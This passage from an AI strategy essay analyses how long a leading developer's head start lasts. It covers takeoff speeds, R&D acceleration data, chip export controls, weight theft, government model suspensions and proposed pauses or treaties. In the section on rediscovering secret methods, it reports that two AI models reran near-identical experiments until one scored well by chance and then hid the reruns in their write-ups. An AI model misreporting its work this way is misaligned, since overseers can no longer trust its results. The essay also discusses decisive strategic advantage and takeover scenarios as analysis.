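The gap in ability can widen without giving the leader more time before a second developer builds a dangerous AI. Suppose the leader builds one six months before the next developer can, and the leader's research then runs five times as fast. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. But the follower still has a dangerous AI at the end of them, and that AI is as dangerous as it would have been if the leader had made no progress. The leader's extra progress helps only if the leader can use it to stop the follower, protect people or solve alignment.

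Faster research can lengthen the window if it starts when the leader's AI is good at research but not yet dangerous. Suppose getting from that stage to dangerous AI would take 30 months at the old pace. The leader reaches the research stage six months before the follower, then works five times as fast and reaches dangerous AI in another six months. The window then depends on how much AI helps the follower.

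| What happens to the follower's research | Window |
|---|---|
| It never speeds up | 30 months |
| It doubles in speed when the follower reaches the first point | 15 months |
| It becomes five times as fast when the follower reaches the first point | 6 months |
| It becomes five times as fast when the leader's does, because the follower buys or steals the leader's tools | about 5 weeks |

A careful leader may also be afraid to run its strongest AI, which the fastest research requires. A follower who isn't worried can use its own AI at full strength, so the leader's caution could narrow the gap just as the danger begins.

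### Abrupt or gradual progress?

Yudkowsky expects takeoff, the climb to superintelligence, to be abrupt. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his long argument about this with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as an example. The step from monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but grows if each leads to 1.001.

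Christiano replies that evolution did not select for scientific ability, whereas AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful. If an easy change made an AI ten times better, somebody would probably have made it already. He therefore expects AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In his picture, several companies and governments advance close together and none controls the outcome.

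Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre stage might last only a month. Astral Codex Ten judged that it had already begun with Codex, the coding model OpenAI released in 2021. If so, it has lasted about five years, which supports Christiano's view but doesn't rule out a later jump. Yudkowsky also accepts that some underlying measure may rise smoothly to the end, but he objects that nobody knows where on the curve an AI becomes able to invent a superweapon.

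The deadline fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. If many well-funded developers advance smoothly and close together, five of them would probably reach any given level within two years. But people would also see more warning signs, and governments would have more time to act, so it is less obvious that the leader would have to stop everyone else by itself.

If takeoff is as abrupt as Yudkowsky expects, a two-year deadline hardly matters once anyone starts one. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would be over before the next developer caught up. While the leader refuses to start, the prospect of a fast takeoff makes waiting more dangerous, because nobody would have time to respond after a careless follower started one.

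### When would a lead be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* whether the frontrunner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* gives his definition as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom's answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. He thought a takeoff of months or a few years could go either way, and Lifland's estimates of one to six years for *AI 2040* mostly fall in that range.

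Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He described such a takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A one-year lead would then be like 10 to 100 years' lead during the Industrial Revolution, which might be enough to conquer a rival. He later found an important flaw in one of his key arguments and published an improved version. A difficulty for any such argument is that followers may speed up too, which would shorten the lead in months.

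A leader with a decisive advantage could stop followers whenever they appeared, so the deadline would matter only until the leader had one. But the leader has to be able to use that advantage. If its power comes from an AI it hasn't aligned, the leader is trying to avoid using that AI at full strength.

In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, modelled a takeoff driven by software alone. Its models start when AI can fully replace human AI researchers. Better software then gives the developer more and better AI researchers, who improve the software again, without any new chips. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest version of the model, progress speeds up if r is above 1. At 1.2, the middle of Forethought's range, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before.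 At 0.4, the bottom of the range, each takes nearly three times as long, so progress soon nearly stops.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who published the fullest Forethought model, estimated a roughly 60% chance that a software-driven takeoff would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. If a leader six months ahead progressed at three times the old pace, it would be 18 months of ordinary progress ahead when the follower began its own takeoff. The follower would still pass each milestone six months after the leader, provided its AI researchers were as good and it had enough chips. So such a takeoff could give the leader a large advantage in ability without lengthening its lead in time.

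Ho and Whitfill, who work on this question at Epoch AI, think the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. They want researchers to run experiments, since arguing over the existing numbers is unlikely to settle the question.

### How much has AI sped up research?

The best evidence about a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they tentatively concluded that AI assistance accounted for most of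 it by October 2026.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If both the estimate and the staff's figure were right, most of the extra work would not be turning into better models. METR found such self-reports hard to interpret.

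Anthropic has kept some of this advantage private. The Indian Express reports that the speed-up came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a one-off jump with Mythos. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked providing "a roadmap for others to go faster".

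A growing lead could go unnoticed. Suppose a follower was six months behind in October 2025 and continued at its old pace, while the leader progressed 1.9 times as fast. A year later, the follower would match what the leader had about nine months earlier, which would not look alarming because it is within the range of lags already measured. But if the leader's AI became dangerous at that point, the follower would need about 17 months at its old pace to reach the same level, so the window would be nearly double the nine-month lag.

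Followers have probably sped up too, since they can also use AI assistants, though nobody has published a study of them like METR's. The true figure is therefore likely to be lower than 17 months, and even 17 months is within Yudkowsky's two years.

METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. That requires AI to do all the work itself, and AI has performed much worse at open-ended research than as an assistant.

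### How well does AI do research on its own?

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, a follower four months behind the leader has AI that can complete tasks a little under half as long, and one two years behind has AI that can complete tasks about a hundredth as long.

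The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

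OpenAI's internal figures are also lower. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that agents succeed half the time on tasks perhaps a tenth as long as METR's estimate of 27 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the best-known forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. But the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the OpenAI data are better evidence that forecasts are too early than that progress will stall.

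AI's weak judgement matters to a leader that hopes to use the window for alignment. If the window is six months and the alignment work would take people about two years, the illustrative model described earlier gives the leader an 8% chance of finishing in time. If AI made the work five times as fast, the chance would be 59%. But alignment research involves a lot of judgement that nobody can check automatically, so AI may speed it up much less than it speeds up coding.

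### Can a follower's AI rediscover a secret method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the closest thing to a direct test. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing baseline and asked each to invent a better way to train a model after pre-training. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper.

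Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. On a more generous reading, it achieved 35%, but its method slowed training a great deal, and its improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement, according to Owen's full report (2026). Both AIs also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups.

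If a leader had kept this method secret, followers could not have recovered it by giving the problem to one of these AIs. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but neither fully solved the task. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments failed. Fable 5 did not fully solve the task either, even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. A follower that obtains a leader's research notes may therefore still need skilled people to make the method work.

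The same result weakens the case for a runaway leader, because AIs that cannot rediscover a method probably can't invent one either. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar difficulties in two case studies, where agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the original researchers rejected both results. The leader's secrets in 2026 are therefore mostly things that people discovered with AI assistance, and followers also employ people with AI assistants.

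One method and a budget of a few thousand dollars per attempt can't show much about what a large company could do. A real follower could run many attempts and use any method that reached the same ability as the leader's. It might also know from the leader's products that a better method exists. If AIs become good at inventing methods, they will probably become good at rediscovering them too, but the leader will have such AIs first.

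### What would keep followers close?

If a leader kept its best models to itself and sold only older ones, rivals could still learn from the older models and use them as research assistants, but they would be weaker than the models the leader's own staff used.

Theft would help a follower much more. A stolen copy of a research-capable model would give the follower the same AI researchers as the leader. The leader would then keep only its advantage in chips and in people who understood the system.

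That advantage in chips may matter more as AI does more of the research, because a developer needs computing power both to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. A company with 200 such researchers would spend about $120 million a year at that rate, before paying for any experiments. Several followers could afford this, but a university group could not. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, which far fewer companies could match.

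But followers can meet the two-year deadline even if their research is slower than the leader's. In the example with 30 months of progress between research-capable and dangerous AI, the follower arrives more than two years after the leader only if AI speeds up the follower's research by less than 25%. Anthropic has probably already had a larger speed-up, and followers can buy or download capable assistants. If the distance were instead ten years of progress at the old pace, a leader working five times as fast would reach dangerous AI three and a half years before a follower working twice as fast. Faster research could therefore extend the leader's head start beyond two years, but only if the leader stayed much faster over a long stretch of progress and nobody stole its models.

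## Do export controls and tighter security lengthen the window?

Export controls on AI chips probably slow Chinese developers by a few months. Good security could prevent a theft that would end the window at once. But neither holds back rivals in the leader's own country, who are usually the closest.

### Which chips can Chinese companies buy?

The United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reports that the White House banned the B30A in November 2025. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had designed this weakened version of its Blackwell chip for the Chinese market. But a month later, President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's best chip of the previous generation.

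The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to refuse licences for such chips by default and now considers each application separately. The seller must show that the exports will not delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that selling an older chip would slow China's efforts to make its own without giving away the American lead.

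Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these older chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remain banned. In late November a Chinese company could still legally seek H200s, but Nvidia was not supplying any.

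### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Chinese companies can also get computing power that the sales figures miss, some of it from smuggled chips. In one case described by dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, American prosecutors say smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers moved over 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips.

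Renting could be a much larger route. In 2023 the bureau banned exporting chips to other countries if they were meant for a Chinese company, but it had earlier advised that selling computing time was a service outside its rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the biggest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there served Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. That is about nine times what Chinese companies own, though they rent only some of it.

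On 16 November 2026, the bureau announced a rule to close this route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and data centres that share a workload count as one. Most buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil also need licences. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

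Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a limit of 750 should stop a Chinese developer from renting enough in one place for a full training run. The limit still allows smaller experiments, and 750 chips could run perhaps ten copies of a model as large as Kimi K3. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so any effect on models will not appear until well into 2027.

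Enforcing export controls depends on suppliers knowing who their customers' customers are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to check where a chip goes after its sale or who uses it remotely. For example, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a report in which researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. These patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on banned Blackwell chips. But the patterns identify the type of chip and not its location, so the developers could have smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad.

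Chinese manufacturers supply the rest. Huawei's Ascend 910C is the best known of their AI chips, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that even Nvidia's weakened B30A would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. China can probably make a lot of processors, but it is short of the fast memory each one needs. The Chinese government has also told companies to avoid Nvidia's products to support domestic suppliers, so American rules are not the only cause of the shortage of AI chips.

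### How a shortage of chips lengthens the lag

A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or take longer to train large ones, and it can test fewer ideas. Serving users also takes chips, so the developer may have to turn customers away and lose revenue and feedback. If AIs take over more of the research, the developer will also be able to run fewer of them.

The earlier catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. Each halving of a follower's compute leaves it one more doubling behind. The table shows the delay if the follower's compute would otherwise double every year, under both estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed.

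| Effect of the controls on the follower | Added delay if the compute needed halves every 3.6 months | Added delay if it halves every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Its compute is halved | 3 months | 5 months |
| Its compute falls by three-quarters | 6 months | 10 months |
| Its compute falls by nine-tenths | 9 months | 16 months |
| It has a tenth of the leader's compute, and that stops growing | 3 months | 11 months |

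To keep a follower from catching up within two years, controls would have to limit it to less than 1/32 of the leader's compute on the slower estimate of progress, or less than 1/400 on the faster one. That might be possible against a small company but would be very difficult against a large country.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, about 14 times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference in what developers can use, because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips and the American companies use many of theirs for other things.

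Even 5% would be a lot of compute for a single project. If the Chinese government pooled every chip that Chinese companies own, it would have about a third of what those five American companies each own on average. If the leader had as much compute as the average American company of the five, the formula gives a catch-up time of only four to seven months. A real project would take longer, because pooling would be disruptive and the chips are of different kinds. But a government that thought a rival was about to build a superintelligence might well try it.

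### How many months have the controls added?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of export controls. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, but researchers cannot observe what the gap would have been if China had been free to buy chips. Chinese developers would probably still have trailed somewhat, because American companies had a head start and more money, so the controls probably account for only part of the gap. If the controls have halved Chinese developers' compute, the formula suggests that they added three to five months.

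The lag did not clearly grow after the controls began. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4 but nine to pass the later o3. This is weak evidence that the controls failed, because they take effect slowly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the first set of rules, so we can infer little from R1's success about what a developer could do under stricter ones. Developers were also learning how to build reasoning models at the time, which let everyone do much more with the same compute.

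The best argument that the controls work is that the gap in compute may be growing. China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen, while the five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If a follower's compute only doubles each year, the ratio of its compute to the leader's halves annually, which adds three to five months to the window each year. The window stops lengthening once the leader has built a dangerous AI, because the follower then has a fixed target.

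Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI (Z.ai abroad), has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". He knows the chip shortage firsthand, but a company that wants more chips and state support also has a reason to stress it. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, which two assessments put only four or five months behind the leaders in hacking ability.

Writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, Anson Ho guessed that the overall difference in compute between American and Chinese developers had not changed much, and that this was why their models had stayed about the same distance apart. He thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, but he was less sure about the longer run.

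### Do controls help China in the end?

Critics argue that the controls push China to develop its own chips and more efficient methods. Chinese companies stepped up their work on AI chips after 2022. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But a company that loses its supplier has to spend more on research to replace what it used to buy, and neither research spending nor patent counts measure how many usable AI chips it made.

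The criticism is more serious if dangerous AI is a long way off. By 2036, a Chinese chip industry that developed under the controls might supply everything Chinese developers need. But if somebody builds a dangerous AI in 2028, the chips China lacks in 2027 will matter much more than the factories it might have in the 2030s. So the later people expect AGI, the more reason they have to favor selling China older chips over strict controls.

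If a shortage of chips leads Chinese developers to find ways of training good models with less compute, and they publish those methods, developers everywhere can use them. Export controls aimed at one country could therefore make it slightly easier for small followers in others to reach a dangerous level.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls. They are probably right, but controls that only delay the spread could still lengthen the window. Export controls also cannot undo a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that they may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already trained.

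### Copying through the front door

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique during talks in July. In the same article, an unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

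The second account fits better with Ho's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but cannot make up for a tenfold shortage. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, a follower that lost access to American models would fall another four to eight months behind, roughly doubling the present lag. The added delay would probably be shorter, because the follower could pay experts to write training data or learn from open-weight models instead.

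Enforcement is hard for a company that sells access to the public. A distiller can spread its questions over many accounts, and each question may look like ordinary use. Sellers can hide their models' reasoning, check who their customers are, or offer their strongest models only to a few of them. Limiting access to a few customers would work best, but sellers would lose the most revenue.

### Stolen models

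A thief who copied the leader's weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) would not need to catch up at all. In a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND identified 38 ways that somebody might steal them and defined five levels of security according to the attackers each should be able to stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who attack whatever looks easy and spend little effort on any one target.
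- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and the company's own staff.
- **SL4:** routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
- **SL5:** the highest-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

A world-endangering AI would be a top-priority target, so a leader that wanted to keep its window would need SL5. RAND thought developers would need years of investment, and probably help from national security agencies, to reach that level. When Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, it did not claim they would stop a state programme specifically targeting the company.

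Defenders can now use AI to find flaws in their own systems, but models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview can also help attackers. If such models make expert hacking cheap, a criminal gang may soon be able to carry out attacks that RAND expected only from states. Developers also have to let many employees, and now many AI agents, work with their models, which makes the weights harder to secure.

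Export controls and security each lengthen the window more when the other is strong. Suppose the next developer would need 12 months to catch up, and thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the model in any month. The leader's head start then lasts about nine months on average. If chip controls double the catch-up time to 24 months, the average head start rises only to about 14 months, because thieves also have more time to succeed. Perfect security, if it were possible, would let the leader keep all 24 months. The 5% figure is invented, but for any steady risk of theft, each month the controls add to the catch-up time lengthens the average head start by less than the month before.

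### The followers that controls cannot reach

Of the eight developers that had passed OpenAI's o1 by April 2026, four were Chinese (Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai). If export controls had somehow stopped all four, four developers instead of eight would have caught up within two years, one fewer than the five Yudkowsky predicts. But the window would have been just as short, because Google DeepMind passed o1 after three months and Anthropic after five, while the first Chinese developer took seven.

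Having fewer followers would still reduce the risk somewhat. If each follower has the one-in-five chance of recklessness assumed earlier, the chance that all of them hold back is 17% with eight followers and 41% with four. The remaining four would also all belong to American companies, so one government could regulate them without negotiating a treaty. That would help only if the government were able and willing to restrain its own companies.

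### Could a government hold back its own developers?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

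Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented this as a grave danger that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic disagreed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too.

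On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls four days later. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

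This showed that a government could take a leading developer's best products off the market within hours, by letter, without passing a law. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, concludes that companies now need permission to release frontier models. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing models before release, but it had not published the framework by October. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

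However, the order restricted access to finished models and did not tell Anthropic to stop building new ones. Three more of the company's models finished training between July and October. A leader or follower that kept a dangerous AI for internal use could therefore have obeyed most of the order without giving up anything important.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model receives only an answer, not the model, so it is doubtful that the company has exported anything. The department might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but its own rules had not treated similar possibilities of copying as an export.

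Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights much better than ordinary use of a model. Export controls on weights could slow development in the United States, because leading developers rely heavily on foreign researchers, and giving a foreign employee access to the weights can count as an export even inside the country. But the controls would be a crude way to make AI safer, since they might exclude some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model, and a developer with enough American staff could continue its work.

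The length of the window also depends on which companies the government restrains. It reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. If it stopped only the leader from developing more capable AI, rivals would use the time to catch up. It would have to restrain the followers to lengthen the window, and the leader and followers together to give everyone more time.

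Such powers have some political support. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear and fair legal process. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress require a written finding of serious harm before the government suspends a model, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. Both proposals would make intervention more predictable, but they concern models a company offers to the public. A careless follower could destroy the world with a model it had never offered to anyone, so a government would have to control training and internal use as well.

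## Could a pause or an international limit on computing power remove the deadline?

Yudkowsky holds that joint restraint by the big developers would only delay the deadline. He is probably right that a fixed limit on computing power would eventually fail. But it could hold for several years, or for a couple of decades if governments also restrained research, which is more time than any company could gain by slowing down alone.

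### Six weeks or three days?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a small slowdown on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

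A day later, Lifland (2026) gave a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true number is slightly higher.

The two figures differ because six weeks is only how late one training run starts. The arrival of dangerous AI depends on everything the company learns and builds, and most of that work continued. Its researchers could still use their best existing models, run experiments and improve the later stages of training. The postponed run will use whatever they found in the meantime, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls the result of delayed training an "algorithmic overhang".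 Anthropic's next product may still come out weeks late, which matters in a close commercial race, but the company can recover most of the lost progress.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

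| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A waiting period has more effect than delaying a single training run because it applies to each new model and keeps researchers from using the best models as assistants. The effect is still small, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the measures he has proposed so far would not gain that much time.

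Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The newsletter still concludes that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk. OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

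These pauses are short because of the deadline. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) describes how a company in Anthropic's position might reason. If it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the AI and a 60% chance when a rival does, it would expect stopping alone to lower the odds of a good outcome. That reasoning depends on a rival building the AI soon and on the company being right about its own 80%.

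### Would followers slow down if the leaders did?

If the leading AI developers slowed down, their followers might slow down too, because they rely on the leaders' work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They copy American models and methods, and can buy training data more cheaply a few months after the Americans do. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow.

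The second figure starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. Past trends suggest that this gives them a lead of about 13 months. (The catch-up formula gives 11 months, using Ho's estimate of efficiency and assuming the followers' compute doubles every year.) The institute thinks distillation lets the Chinese developers close about half of that lead.

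If American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would be learning from models six months older, so the real gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. Limits on American companies' compute or on their use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

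This is a fair correction to the assumption that followers would keep advancing at a constant speed while the leader stands still. But 13 or 14 months is still well within Yudkowsky's two years. And if American companies stopped completely, Chinese developers could use everything already published or stolen until they caught up, and would need to make their own discoveries only after that.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. In *On Dario’s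 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that this objection seems to be about a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody.

Pausing is riskier for a leader that has already built a dangerous AI. Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that such systems, or the methods for building them, might well leak or be stolen during the delay. A pause before anyone has a dangerous AI leaves much less to steal. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready.

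### From a pivotal act to a treaty

MIRI has given up its hope that a careful project would end the period of danger with an aligned AGI. In January 2024 it announced that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that its main aim was now to persuade governments to agree to a halt. Yudkowsky had already called for one in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to set a worldwide limit on the compute anyone could use to train an AI, lower it as algorithms improved, and enforce it with air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary.

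An international limit on computing power would still follow the logic of *AGI Ruin*, that somebody has to stop every builder, but governments would do it with inspectors and laws before anyone had a dangerous AI. If such a treaty is possible, Yudkowsky is wrong that only a dangerous AI could stop the other builders. In 2022 he thought a treaty wasn't possible, and he remains pessimistic about it.

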